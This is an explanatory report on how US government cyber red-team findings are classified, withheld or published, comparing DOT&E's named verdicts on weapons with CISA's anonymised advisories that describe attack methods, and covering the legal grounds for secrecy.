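# Classification and public reporting of government cyber red-team results

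## What a government red-team report contains and who may read it

A cyber red team is a group of testers who imitate a real adversary by attacking a computer system with the authority of its owner or the government. They look for a way in, spread from machine to machine, and see how long they can stay before anyone notices. In the United States, government red teams test weapons, military networks and civilian agencies, as well as privately owned infrastructure when the operator agrees. Each team then writes a report on what it did and found. Officials publish parts of some of these reports and withhold the rest, and they disagree with auditors, Congress and one another about which parts should be public.

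The Department of Defense (DoD) had ten accredited red teams in September 2019, according to its Office of Inspector General. Under the department's instruction *DoD Cyber Red Teams* (2024), the National Security Agency certifies each team and US Cyber Command, the military's cyber headquarters, accredits it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), whose director reports to the Secretary of Homeland Security, does most of the civilian work. CISA (2024) describes one kind of assessment in which the team spends months inside a network without notice, as a hostile state's hackers would, and then works through the weaknesses with the defenders.

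Take an invented but ordinary finding. A red team discovers that an agency keeps a file of administrator passwords on a shared drive open to every employee, and uses the file to take over the whole network. A report on that finding can disclose five separate things:

1. The name of the target, meaning the agency, weapon or company that the team attacked.
2. The verdict, which is the tester's overall judgement, for example that a weapon is "not survivable" against a given level of cyber threat.
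3. Rates and counts, such as how many of the tested systems fell, or how many days the team went unnoticed.
4. The method of attack: here the password file, where it sat, and what the team did with it.
5. The fix, meaning whether the organisation has closed the hole.

A report can disclose the target's name, the method, the verdict or the fix without disclosing the others. CISA's advisory describes the method in detail but omits the name, while a weapons tester can publish the name and the verdict without the method. Once a hole is fixed, a method that relied on it is of little use against that target, although other organisations may well have left the same hole open.

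### From the test to the public

The trusted agents, a few staff at the tested organisation who know that the intruder is a tester, are the first to learn of the password file. In the Pentagon, they sign a non-disclosure agreement before they receive any red-team information. Nobody else knows about the test while it runs, because it would show very little about defenders who were expecting an attack.

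The finding should then go to whoever can repair the flaw. The Department of Defense instruction requires each part of the department to pass findings to everyone responsible for corrective action, to put one senior security official in charge of tracking them, and to document what it did to "accept, mitigate, or remediate" every flaw. An organisation may accept a risk as long as it records the decision. The tracking official reports to Cyber Command, the National Security Agency, the organisation's own leadership and the commanders concerned; the list of recipients includes no committee of Congress.

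The instruction gives the tested organisation no right to suppress a finding at this step, but a finding can still stall. In *Better Reporting and Certification Processes Can Improve Red Teams' Effectiveness* (2012), the DoD Office of Inspector General concluded that the teams did not report effectively. Its follow-up audit of March 2020 recalls that they failed to report effectively even to the organisations they had tested, and found that nobody in the Pentagon was responsible for ensuring that its components acted on the results. Nextgov's *Pentagon's cyber red teams get clearer roles, governance* (2024) traces the new instruction to that gap. These failures had little to do with secrecy, since people entitled to the information either did not get it or did not act on it.

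A civilian agency cannot refuse a red-team test by CISA, which says the federal information security statute lets it look for flaws in federal civilian systems "with or without advance notice to or authorization from agencies". The tested agency does have some influence over what is published, because CISA drafted its public advisory "in coordination with the assessed organization". It is hard to tell from that phrase how close this influence comes to a veto.

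The finding next goes to the agency head, who has the most power to withhold it and often the most to lose from its release. Two kinds of official exist partly to get around this problem. One, found only at the Pentagon, is the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, which is also the name of the office), who judges whether weapons work under realistic combat conditions. The Director is a civilian appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate. Under *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, the Director is independent of the officials who buy weapons, has access to any Pentagon record the job requires, and may take a view to the Secretary of Defense "without obtaining the approval or concurrence of any other official". The President can remove the Director but must give both houses of Congress the reasons.

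Agencies across the government have inspectors general, auditors who are independent of agency management and report to both the agency head and Congress. They check whether red teams do their work properly and whether anyone fixes the problems the teams find. Some also run their own break-in tests.

Congressional committees' access depends a good deal on whose finding it is. At DOT&E, the Director "shall comply with requests from Congress" for information about operational testing, and also sends Congress an annual report. But a committee that wants a particular finding about a civilian agency generally has to know enough to ask for it. Members, and staff with the right clearance, can read classified material but cannot repeat it at an open hearing.

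Congress also has its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines the executive branch. The comptroller general leads it for a single 15-year term, longer than any president can serve. By late November 2026, President Trump had nominated Eric Ueland, a senior official in the White House budget office, to the post. GAO depends on agencies for its evidence. *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that GAO could not establish whether six agencies had followed their security rules, and that two of them disputed its authority to investigate at all.

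On November 20, 2026, President Trump signed an order requiring federal contractors to notify the White House of any congressional request about their work with the executive branch and to withhold communications that officials consider privileged. A company that disobeys could lose its contracts, according to Higham (2026), *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress*. Contractors serve on the Pentagon's cyber assessment teams, so the order applies to people who may have found the vulnerabilities themselves. It is not yet clear whether the White House would treat a test result as a privileged communication.

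The public is the last to learn of the finding, and does so if the testers or the agency publish it, if GAO or an inspector general writes about it, or if somebody obtains the record under the Freedom of Information Act. An agency can influence all of these. Before GAO publishes, for instance, the audited department may decide that the draft contains protected information. *The Bunker*, a newsletter of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, described in July 2026 how the Pentagon marked an entire GAO report about the F-35 fighter as protected. GAO released only the title, while some lawmakers could read the full text.

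### The legal grounds for withholding

An official who wants to keep the password file from the public needs a legal ground, and the strongest is classification. The rules are in the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1* lists as the order now in force. An official with classification authority must find that release could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be "able to identify or describe the damage". The information must also fit one of eight categories, one of which covers "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, installations, infrastructures" and similar things "relating to the national security". An open password file at a missile command easily fits that category, but the same file at an agency that runs campgrounds probably does not.

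The order also forbids officials to classify information in order to "conceal violations of law, inefficiency, or administrative error" or to "prevent embarrassment to a person, organization, or agency". Nearly every red-team finding embarrasses somebody, but the ban depends on the official's purpose. An embarrassing flaw is usually dangerous too, so officials nearly always have an honest security reason to classify it, which weakens the ban in practice. The order also tells officials not to classify information when they have significant doubt about the need to, but it adds that this rule gives nobody a right to go to court.

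Another clause lets officials classify a compilation of "individually unclassified" items if together they reveal "an additional association or relationship" that meets the standard for classification and that the separate items do not show. This is the legal basis for the aggregation argument, the claim that an adversary can assemble published scraps into something harmful. A table of a hundred test results does not qualify merely because it is long; someone must identify the additional association or relationship it reveals.

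Classification lasts ten years by default, though an official can extend it to 25. Information should be declassified sooner if it stops meeting the standard for classification. Repairing a flaw may be a reason to declassify information about it, but the order leaves that judgement to an official, who can argue that the same technique still works elsewhere.

The person who marks a red-team report as classified often lacks original classification authority. Staff may apply markings without it when they copy or summarise classified material or follow a written classification guide. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that an Air Force notice of August 2026 put the number of Pentagon officials with original authority in the hundreds and cited high error rates and frequent over-classification. To address these problems, the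 Pentagon proposes a small trial of an AI system that would eventually become the single reference for all classification decisions. Anyone who lawfully holds a document may challenge its marking and appeal to an interagency panel. A citizen who has never seen the document cannot use that procedure, but may request a declassification review under a separate one in the order.

Much red-team material falls below this threshold and becomes controlled unclassified information, or CUI. Executive Order 13556, issued in 2010, created the category for unclassified information that "requires safeguarding or dissemination controls" under a law, regulation or government-wide policy. CUI replaced labels such as "For Official Use Only". The Pentagon still treated the order as current in its 2026 legislative proposals. CUI is far easier to apply than classification because nobody has to describe damage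 to national security. A former contractor now at POGO recalled the general guidance as "when in doubt, mark it as CUI".

A CUI marking has less legal force than its users tend to assume. Under the 2010 order, the marking does not affect whether a disclosure law applies, including for disclosures to Congress. Someone who requests a CUI document under the Freedom of Information Act should therefore receive it unless one of the Act's exemptions applies.

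Exemption 1 covers classified records. It protects matters "specifically authorized under criteria established by an Executive order to be kept secret", but only if they are "in fact properly classified", which gives a judge at least some room to question the classification. An agency may even classify documents after someone has requested them, if a very senior official takes part and reviews them one by one.

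Exemption 3 of the Freedom of Information Act covers records that another statute protects. For military systems, that statute is section 130e of Title 10. Congress passed it at the end of 2011, some months after the Supreme Court's decision in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* stopped agencies from using a broader exemption for security material. As of August 2026, section 130e applies to "sensitive but unclassified information" that would reveal vulnerabilities in the Pentagon's critical infrastructure which, if exploited, would probably cause significant disruption or damage. The definition includes "vulnerability assessments prepared by or on behalf of the Department of Defense", a description that fits red-team reports well.

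Section 130e exempts a report from disclosure only if the Secretary determines in writing that the public interest in disclosure "does not outweigh preventing the disclosure". The Secretary must give the basis for that determination to anyone who asks.

CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* reported in July 2026 that the Pentagon wants to widen this protection. The draft bill, *Treatment under Freedom of Information Act*, would keep the written determination and the balancing test but extend the protection from critical infrastructure to CUI that reveals vulnerabilities in "national defense operations or programs". The drafters concede in their explanation that only some categories of CUI now have a basis in law.

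Civilian agencies have no general equivalent of section 130e for flaws in their own systems. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 created an Exemption 3 provision for "critical infrastructure" information that the Department of Homeland Security obtains, as the Department of Justice's *Homeland Security Law Contains New Exemption 3 Statute* (2003) explains. That provision matters mainly when the tested system is in private hands. Agencies have turned to Exemption 7(E), which protects law-enforcement techniques, to withhold their own unclassified flaws. Some courts have accepted it for details of computer security, although a flaw such as a password file on a shared drive is hard to describe as a law-enforcement technique.

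CISA also marks its documents with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that security teams around the world use to show how widely recipients may share a document. RED limits it to the individuals who receive it, AMBER to their organisation and its clients (or to the organisation alone, in a stricter version), and GREEN to the wider security community. CLEAR, the label on the 2024 advisory, means that "disclosure is not limited". The issuer chooses the label, and may choose CLEAR when the information carries "minimal or no foreseeable risk of misuse". The protocol is a convention that recipients follow so that they keep receiving each other's warnings. Its standard disclaims any effect on freedom-of-information laws, so an agency that wants to refuse a request for an AMBER report still needs an exemption under those laws.

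## The case for naming the system and publishing the verdict

People who want test results published with the system's name argue that naming it forces somebody to answer for the failure. If the Pentagon's tester reports that a particular network component failed, a committee knows which office to summon and a reporter knows which contractor to call. Without the name, every manager can assume the failure was in somebody else's system.

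Congress held roughly this view when it created DOT&E in 1983. The original statute, whose history appears in Counsel Stack's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, required the Director's report on each major weapon to reach the armed services and appropriations committees "in precisely the same form and with precisely the same content" as the Secretary of Defense had received it. The repetition of "precisely the same" suggests that Congress expected someone to soften the text along the way. The Secretary could attach comments, and the Pentagon could not move a weapon into full production until the committees had the report. Congress removed these provisions in 1989, but as POGO points out, the law still requires DOT&E to test whether weapons are ready for combat before mass production.

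POGO argues for publication on behalf of the troops who use the weapons. It writes that before DOT&E existed, they received inadequately tested weapons, such as the M16 rifle, that failed in combat. In August 2026 the group accused the Pentagon of "undermining public access to DOT&E". It welcomed efforts by two Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts and Representative Donald Norcross of New Jersey, to get Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to reverse the trend.

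The verdict should be published, not just given to Congress in secret, because members can question a general about it at an open hearing only if it is public. Publication also informs members on other committees who would never have thought to ask for it.

### The law behind the annual report

Most of DOT&E's public verdicts appear in its annual report, which covers the federal fiscal year, October to September. Section 139(h) of Title 10 of the U.S. Code sets the report's terms in five clauses.

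Clause 1 requires the Director to summarise the year's operational tests, including live-fire tests. Clause 2 requires the Director to send the report by January 31 "concurrently" to the Secretary of Defense, the under secretaries for acquisition and research, the heads of the military departments, and Congress, so no official gets the finished report early enough to hold it back from the others.

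Missing the deadline carries no penalty. The fiscal 2024 edition was out by January 31, 2025, when the news story *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) described its contents. The next edition reached Congress and the Secretary on March 13, 2026 (DOT&E, 2026), about six weeks late.

Clause 2 also used to have an expiry date, which Congress postponed twice and deleted in December 2021. Congress evidently thinks the reporting duty still applies, although an editorial note to the section lists it among those that a general law ended that same month. An official might cite the note to avoid reporting, but Congress has since amended clause 3, and in December 2025 it ordered the Director to cover three more subjects in "the annual report required by section 139(h)".

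From 1994, clause 3 required a Director who sent Congress a classified report to send an unclassified version at the same time. Because CUI is by definition unclassified, a report marked CUI met the wording even though the public could not read it. Congress amended the clause in December 2022, after DOT&E had produced a restricted edition of its fiscal 2021 report. A Director who submits a classified or CUI report must now also submit a version that "is unclassified and does not require safeguarding or dissemination controls".

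The clause sets no minimum content for the open version. A page that names a missile and adds that its assessment is classified would seem to comply.

Clause 4 requires the Director's comments and recommendations, including on funding and test facilities. Since 2002 it has also required an account of every waiver of, or departure from, an agreed test plan. This account is useful because a programme can most reliably avoid a bad verdict by not being tested.

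Under clause 5, the Director must invite comments from the heads of the military departments, set a deadline for them, and print them in an appendix. If the department heads miss the deadline, the report can be published without their comments as long as it notes the omission. A department whose weapon failed can therefore reply in the report but can't block it. This arrangement is clearer than CISA's, which published its advisory "in coordination with" the organisation it had breached.

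Section 139(h) requires the Director to submit an open version of the report to Congress, but it doesn't require anyone to publish it. That requirement comes from a separate statute. As POGO quotes it, the Pentagon must post on "a publicly accessible Internet website" any report that it or one of its elements must by law send to Congress. POGO cited both laws in August 2026, after DOT&E had removed the links to its old reports.

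### What an entry gives away

Entries in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) mostly follow a fixed layout. DOT&E describes the system and its mission, names the main contractors and the towns they work from, and judges whether the testing was adequate. It then gives its verdict on effectiveness (whether troops can do the job with the system), suitability (whether they can keep it running and learn to use it) and survivability (which includes whether it can withstand cyberattack). It ends with recommendations to particular offices.

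Readers can learn a lot from the few lines in the entry on the Pentagon's public key infrastructure. The system issues the digital certificates that people and machines use to prove their identity on military networks. One component, called Non-Person Entity, issues them to devices such as workstations and web servers. DOT&E judged it "not survivable against moderate capability cyber threats" in a November 2021 report and a January 2023 classified annex. The programme office then mitigated all but one of the problems, but it ran no further operational cyber test of the component before the full deployment decision, which the National Security Agency declared in April 2025.

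An outsider can learn from this entry that the agency that certifies the Pentagon's red teams put a component into full service with one known problem outstanding and without an operational test of the other repairs. The entry identifies the agency's senior acquisition executive as the official who signed the decision in December 2024, so the outsider knows which office to ask, and it names General Dynamics Mission Systems as the component's prime contractor. It does not reveal how the testers got in or whether the remaining problem alone would let them in again. The verdict was more than four years old when this edition repeated it.

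DOT&E's entry on the Key Management Infrastructure, which generates and distributes encryption keys, shows that a report can be classified while its verdict is published. DOT&E calls the new release "not operationally suitable" because users had problems with support and training, and particularly with the tracking of their fault reports. It found the release effective, except that an upgrade broke a feature for delivering keys over the network. The cyber assessment had not yet happened, but a hasty reader could mistake the verdict for a cyber result because the entry refers several times to a classified report of June 2025. DOT&E kept only further details for that report.

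DOT&E withheld much more about the Army's Precision Strike Missile. It classified its whole assessment of the missile's progress, including cyber survivability, and the public entry gives only the date of the report, July 2025. The public entries on the key system and the missile both satisfy clause 3, although only the key system's entry contains a verdict.

Some entries are embarrassing even without a verdict. The Global Command and Control System – Joint gives US commanders their shared picture of a battlefield. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, postponed cyber tests of the current version into 2026 because the command due to support them was unavailable. DOT&E had raised the need for those tests in its two previous reports and did so again. The entry informs Congress that a central command system has gone another year without the tests, while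 revealing little to an adversary.

Readers can also track DOT&E's recommendations from year to year, because it notes which ones it has made before. In its reports for fiscal 2022 through 2025, it urged the F-35 programme to correct cyber deficiencies promptly and verify the corrections. Testers found additional deficiencies in fiscal 2025. This record is also evidence against the stronger claim that publicly naming a system is enough to get its deficiencies fixed, since the F-35 still has them after four years of being named.

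Offices whose systems are named sometimes respond. DOT&E found that MedCOP, a medical display for commanders, was "not operationally effective" because it showed inaccurate data from outside sources. The programme office has since added automated data feeds and released an unclassified version for forward units that could not reach the secret network. It is hard to credit publicity for these changes, because the test took place in November 2023 and DOT&E did not publish its full report until May 2025. The office may have started the work long before the public heard of the problem.

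### Cyber exercises: the names stay and the results go

DOT&E handles its tests of military headquarters differently. Congress ordered its Cyber Assessment Program, which began in fiscal 2003 and sends red teams against the combatant commands (the joint headquarters that direct US operations in a region, or in a field such as transport) and the armed services, mostly during large exercises. Congress values the program enough to have protected it by name in a December 2025 law. Until the end of September 2027, the Secretary of Defense may not shrink or move it without first sending the defence committees a plan and waiting 30 days.

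The annual report has a chapter on this work that has varied in detail. DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* chapter for fiscal 2017 listed the weapons and other systems that had completed cyber tests, including the F-35 and the Virginia-class submarine. It also listed 12 events by command, most with the name of the exercise. The chapters for later years give the following figures.

| Fiscal year | Assessments under the program | Other figures in the chapter |
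|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 12 events | cyber tests of 30 acquisition programmes |
| 2019 | 38 events and 6 long-running red-team operations | more than 60 cyber tests of 36 acquisition programmes |
| 2020 | 27 events and 6 long-running operations | more than 36 tests of 23 programmes; typical cost of an assessment, $400,000 to $800,000 |
| 2021 | 45 | 10 major exercises, by name |
| 2022 | 49 | at least 2 commands where red teams got nowhere |
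| 2023 | 50 | 9 commands and 4 services assessed |
| 2025 | 72 | 9 physical break-in missions; 6 reports on the Joint Fires Network |

The totals for 2023 and 2025 come from adding up the chapters' lists; for 2025, DOT&E gives only "more than 70". Small discrepancies are hard for outsiders to resolve. DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* chapter for fiscal 2019 lists 44 assessments and operations, but the fiscal 2020 chapter gives 46 for 2019. The 2020 chapter also reports that the combined total, including weapons tests, fell from 114 events in 2019 to 69 in 2020. DOT&E attributes the fall largely to the pandemic. By fiscal 2022, the chapter no longer had a combined total or a list of tested weapons, so readers must now search the individual entries to find out which weapons went through cyber tests.

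All these figures measure activity. None of the chapters gives the share of commands that the red teams penetrated, or the number of days they went unnoticed. The 2017 chapter reports that defenders had become more likely to detect the red teams over the three years from fiscal 2014, but doesn't give the likelihood at the start or end of that period. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program* chapter for fiscal 2021 draws on seven years of exercises, which should be enough to calculate a rate, but it presents the results in words, reporting that red teams have difficulty doing damage where trained people actively defend a network.

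DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* chapter for fiscal 2023 says that the office prepared a classified report on every command and service assessment. The public version says that perimeter defences worked at "most" of them and that red teams were generally successful once inside. It lists the commands but doesn't give each one's result.

DOT&E does not name commands even when their results are impressive. Its *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* chapter for fiscal 2022 reports that at two or more unnamed commands, the red teams could not penetrate the headquarters network, or could not move around in it after the exercise organisers had given them access. In fiscal 2025, teams carried out nine missions to get physically inside secure military sites, and found weaknesses at "multiple" facilities that would have let an attacker into the networks. The chapter lists the commands and services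 where these missions took place, but does not identify which of them had the weaknesses.

There is at least one exception to this reticence. In 2017 DOT&E wrote that red teams found it "easy to operate undetected across large networks like the Air Force Information Network", which had about 800,000 users. The chapter contrasts that network with small headquarters networks, which had at least one defender for every few hundred users. DOT&E named the network, gave a verdict and hinted that there were too few defenders for so many users, without revealing anything that would help someone break in.

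DOT&E does not explain why it publishes verdicts on weapons but not on headquarters. One plausible reason is that it depends on the goodwill of commanders, who decide how much disruption to allow in an exercise. DOT&E has complained for years that they allow too little, and they might allow even less if they expected a public verdict on their headquarters. But the argument for naming applies at least as strongly to headquarters, since each has a commander who could be asked to explain the result.

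The public material does at least show Congress which reports to request. DOT&E publishes the titles and dates of its other reports, and the list for fiscal 2024 includes cyber assessments of US European Command and the Navy, both from November 2023. A committee that wants the Navy's results can request that report by name. DOT&E issued 47 reports that year, 29 of which evaluated particular systems, according to its *Executive Summary*.

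Readers can also check whether DOT&E delivers the reports it promises. DOT&E had said it would publish an early report on the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture, the set of tools that US Cyber Command uses for its own operations. In its fiscal 2024 edition, DOT&E acknowledged that it had not done so and announced a classified report for early 2025 instead. A year later, it wrote that nobody had tested the architecture as a whole in fiscal 2025 and that it lacked the data to judge the system. DOT&E has not published a verdict, but readers of the successive reports can see that one is overdue.

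### Does a named failure get an answer?

The Joint Regional Security Stacks are probably the best test of the argument in these chapters. Each stack is a room-sized set of equipment meant to centralise network defence for a whole region. In the 2017 chapter, DOT&E named the programme and reported that the Army and Air Force had begun installing the stacks in 2016 without the usual independent cyber assessment. An assessment in September 2017 found important deficiencies in the technology and in users' training, which the programme's new leaders said they would address.

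Two years later DOT&E named the stacks again. The Pentagon was still installing them on its unclassified network to meet a schedule, even though several assessments had indicated that they did not help against realistic threats. In fiscal 2020 red teams attacked the version built for the secret network. This time the Defense Information Systems Agency shut down the existing stacks on that network, partly because of the findings, and the Pentagon's chief information officer postponed installing any more until fiscal 2023.

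Officials eventually shut the stacks down, but only on one of the two networks and three years after the first public criticism. DOT&E credits the new test results and does not mention publicity. The officials had the classified findings and might have done the same if no outsider had ever heard of the programme. Publication clearly did make the delay visible, because without the names, a reader of the 2017 and 2019 chapters could not have known that DOT&E was criticising the same equipment.

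GAO has gotten quicker results in civilian government. Around 2000, its own testers broke into agencies' networks, and its public reports named the agencies. In May 1998 GAO reported that it had gained access to sensitive information at the State Department and that the intrusion had gone largely undetected. In July 2000 it reported that the systems behind most of the Environmental Protection Agency's work were riddled with security weaknesses. The agency had already cut its connection to the internet that February, as the chairman of a House committee drew public attention to GAO's early findings.

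GAO named the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), so neither could assume the findings were about another agency. GAO also disclosed a little more than DOT&E usually does by describing the kinds of weakness it had found, such as poor access control, while leaving out the instructions an intruder would need. The EPA's reaction was close to what advocates of naming hope for, but it interrupted the agency's services. The EPA disconnected itself because it had no better option left, and an earlier private warning might have allowed it to make repairs while its services kept running.

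### A verdict that outsiders cannot check

A reader who accepts the verdict "not survivable" is relying on the tester. The one problem still open in the Pentagon's certificate component could be trivial or could undo all the other repairs, and readers can't tell which from the published entry. The programme office says it mitigated the other problems, but this is equally hard to assess because no operational test followed.

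A passing grade is even harder to interpret, because it depends on the attackers' skill. In its 2019 chapter, DOT&E wrote that most of the military's red teams operated at or below the "moderate" threat level, and that none could routinely imitate an advanced state. DOT&E found that another part of the certificate system, which manages login tokens, was survivable at the moderate level. That finding is useful, but it is not evidence that the component would withstand attacks by China or Russia.

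Anyone who thinks a verdict is unfair has the same difficulty. A military department can publish its objection under clause 5, but it would have to describe the testers' route to show that the route was unrealistic. People with clearances therefore argue over the details, while the public sees only the verdict and perhaps a short protest.

Supporters of the model can reply that this is why Congress gave the Director so much independence, and that cleared committee staff and GAO can examine what the public cannot. That is fair, but it makes the value of each verdict depend on the office's standing. Carroll Quade, who signed the fiscal 2025 report, was performing the Director's duties without holding the Senate-confirmed post.

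Omitting the method also limits who can benefit from the annual report. An engineer at another agency that runs a similar certificate service can learn from the report that the Pentagon's version failed, but will find nothing in it that helps them check their own service for the same fault.

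## The case for publishing the findings without the name

CISA writes its red-team advisories for engineers who defend other networks. It holds that they need to know how an attack worked, why nobody noticed it and what would have stopped it, and that they can learn all of this without knowing whose network it was. When CISA (2023) published the first of these advisories, on a large infrastructure operator, it said it wanted to give defenders "proactive steps" against similar attacks.

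CISA treats the name as something other defenders don't need. GAO's weapons auditors also left out the names when they reported on the Pentagon's cyber tests in 2018, but they had to do so to keep the report unclassified.

### Five months inside a civilian agency

CISA's most detailed account of a test on the government itself is advisory AA24-193A, published on July 11, 2024. It describes a test of a large civilian agency under SILENTSHIELD, CISA's programme of no-notice tests. According to CISA, the test took about eight months of 2023. The team acted as an intruder for the first five months, then spent the other three helping the agency's staff find out what the team had done.

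The team got in through a public web server that the agency had not patched against a known flaw, and through a phishing email that an employee opened. The server gave the team control of one part of the network. The email led to the main office network, where a former employee had left a file of passwords on an open shared drive. The invented finding in the first section is therefore fairly realistic. Two of the accounts in the file had broad privileges, and nobody had changed their passwords in more than eight years. The team used them to take over the whole office network and reach the agency's most sensitive servers, which had no noticeable extra protection. It then moved into a partner agency's network, and from there onto a machine belonging to another partner.

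The red team told the trusted agents about the unpatched server soon after breaking in, but the agency took more than two weeks to install the patch and did not investigate the affected servers thoroughly. Around that time, somebody released working attack code for the flaw, and CISA found that an unknown third party had exploited it. CISA does not make clear whether the exploitation happened at this agency or elsewhere. The difference matters to anyone whose records the agency holds, because the team found personal information on the network.

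The agency's security operations centre, the staff who watch for intruders, learned of the test only when the red team announced itself in the fifth month. By then the agency had plenty of evidence of the attack, but it was spread among people who did not talk to each other. Security software had detected several of the team's tools, including the first phishing payload, but staff did not always read the alerts. System administrators spent weeks investigating odd behaviour on the servers without the operations centre knowing.

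CISA sets out 16 findings. Some are technical, such as the lack of barriers between parts of the network, but many concern habits and organisation:

- The agency kept logs for only 60 to 90 days, and moved some important data into storage without analysing it.
- Defenders did not monitor one type of outgoing traffic because they believed their parent organisation was doing so.
- Investigators discussed the intrusion over accounts in the network that the intruder controlled.
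- Defenders had grown used to catching the agency's own red teams, whose methods they knew, and missed nearly everything done by a team with different ones.

An engineer or manager at another organisation can check for every one of these. The last should worry anyone reassured by passing an in-house test.

CISA also labels each of the team's steps with a code from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, so defenders can look up the technique and search for signs of it. It pairs the findings with recommended remedies, and it urges software manufacturers to stop shipping products with default passwords and to stop charging extra for logs. None of these readers would gain anything from the agency's name.

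CISA leaves out more than the agency's name. It doesn't identify the partner agencies or the officials responsible for the failures, and it reports "measurable improvements" in the defenders' response times without giving the times. It says the agency removed over 30 percent of the accounts that its Windows software used to run services and rebuilt whole clusters of servers from scratch, but it doesn't say which of the 16 findings remained open. CISA, which drafted the report with the agency's help, also credits the agency with having "promptly planned for and resolved" several problems, even though the agency took two weeks to patch a server that the red team was already inside.

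The advisory came out about a year and a half after the test began and at least six months after it ended. CISA doesn't explain the delay. Part of it may have been to allow time for repairs, which would justify it, because the text would have been very useful to an intruder before the vulnerabilities were fixed. That reason applies less well to the lessons about unread alerts and separate teams. Other agencies could have acted on those in 2023, and a two-page summary would have revealed nothing about how to get into the tested agency.

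### An operator that asked for the test

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (advisory AA24-326A) followed on November 21, 2024. This time an infrastructure operator had requested the test, which took about three months. The network had better defences than the agency's, but they were still inadequate. The team sent phishing emails to 13 people. One recipient ran the malicious files, but a safeguard that the team didn't know about blocked them. The team then found a tool for controlling a public server that somebody had left on the server, probably after an earlier scheme that invited outsiders to look for flaws. It used the tool to get in, and controlled the office network about two weeks later. It never found a way into the network that runs the operator's physical equipment, though it could tamper with data that came from there.

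CISA formally notified the operator of the flaw, and the defenders began to hunt. Over several weeks they cut the team back to four machines. The team and the trusted agents then decided that the defenders should only watch, so that the test could continue. Publishing only the verdict "compromised" would have left all of this out and been rather unfair to the defenders.

The most embarrassing finding concerns the operator's leaders. Their own security staff had found and reported the flaw before CISA arrived, but the leaders had given it a low priority because they misjudged the risk. CISA lists this among its main lessons, in a text it drafted in coordination with the operator. It is hard to imagine a company agreeing to publish that under its own name. This is probably the best evidence for CISA's model, because an organisation that isn't named can let CISA publish what other boards most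 need to read.

### Four advisories in three and a half years

CISA has no equivalent of the January 31 deadline in DOT&E's statute, and it publishes red-team advisories irregularly.

| Published | Target, as CISA describes it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | a large infrastructure operator with "mature" security | the team kept lasting access and moved between several sites |
| July 2024 | a large federal civilian agency | full control of the network; the team announced itself after five months |
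| November 2024 | an infrastructure operator | full control of the office network; defenders caught part of the intrusion |
| August 2026 | a government-sector body and a water utility | full control of both networks; only the utility noticed the break-in |

Three of the four came out within 21 months, and none came out in the next 21. CISA published advisory AA25-212A in 2025, but it reports on a search for real intruders that CISA carried out with the Coast Guard, not on a red-team exercise.

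The newest advisory, AA26-237A, is the most useful of the four as evidence because it compares two organisations. WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope, With* (2026) reports that the team tested both at the same time with nearly identical methods. *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated* (Starks, 2026) describes the results. At the government body, the team read the security staff's email and watched alerts about its activity arrive there, but nobody responded. Thousands of false alarms had buried the real ones, and CISA also blamed poor communication between departments. At the water utility, three employees clicked on a malicious link, and the defenders isolated their machines after 2, 10 and 20 minutes.

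The team could not get any further at the utility on its own, so the trusted agents gave it the access it would have had if nobody had noticed. From there it took over the network, and the defenders caught it again when it approached the systems that control the water equipment. Because the methods were so similar, the difference in outcome probably had a lot to do with how the two groups of defenders worked. Comparing the two cases gives a more specific lesson than a single case could, although it still rests on only two organisations.

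Journalists wrote opposite headlines from the same CISA text. CyberScoop reported in its headline that the water sector passed, while Paganini (2026) used the headline *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*. Both are defensible, and readers can see why because CISA describes the route the red team took as well as the result.

It is less clear how many more advisories CISA will be able to write. In March 2025 Christopher Chenoweth, a contract tester for CISA, posted that the Department of Government Efficiency had cut an entire red team and its support staff, more than 100 people, and then a second team. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Administration Shakes Up CISA with Staff and Funding Cuts* quotes the post. CISA replied that it had not "laid off" its red team, but had ended contracts without affecting its own employees. Both accounts can be true, because the people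 Chenoweth described were contractors. CISA also said its red teams were working "without interruption", but did not say how many testers it had before or after the cuts.

*Another round of layoffs hits cyber defense agency* (Axios, 2025) reported that about 774 CISA employees had taken buyouts before the October layoffs. *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* (Starks, 2026) put the total loss at around 1,000 workers by September 2026. That month CISA dropped six free assessments for infrastructure operators, partly because of its workload, according to *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators* (Geller, 2026). The six were mostly reviews and surveys of an operator's readiness, for example for ransomware, and none was a red-team test.

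The cancelled assessments show how little CISA publishes about its own work. *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources* (Alger, 2026) quotes Denis Calderone, a security executive, who pointed out that no public data showed how many operators had used the assessments or what difference they had made. Five House Democrats had a similar complaint in August, when they asked GAO to study the cuts because Congress did not know enough about them (Geller, 2026, *House Democrats ask GAO to study CISA workforce cuts*). CISA has since begun a yearlong review of what it can do, which *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes as part of the agency's rebuilding.

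The cuts coincided with the long gap between advisories but may not have caused it. CISA could have kept testing and published less. Outsiders can't tell, because CISA decides which tests become advisories, and readers of the four advisories have no list of the other tests. A remark in the November 2024 advisory suggests that there are many. CISA writes that taking over an organisation's central directory of accounts is "not unusual" in its red-team work, and that few defenders can secure and monitor the directory well. An actual rate would have been more useful and would not have identified anyone.

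### GAO's nameless weapons

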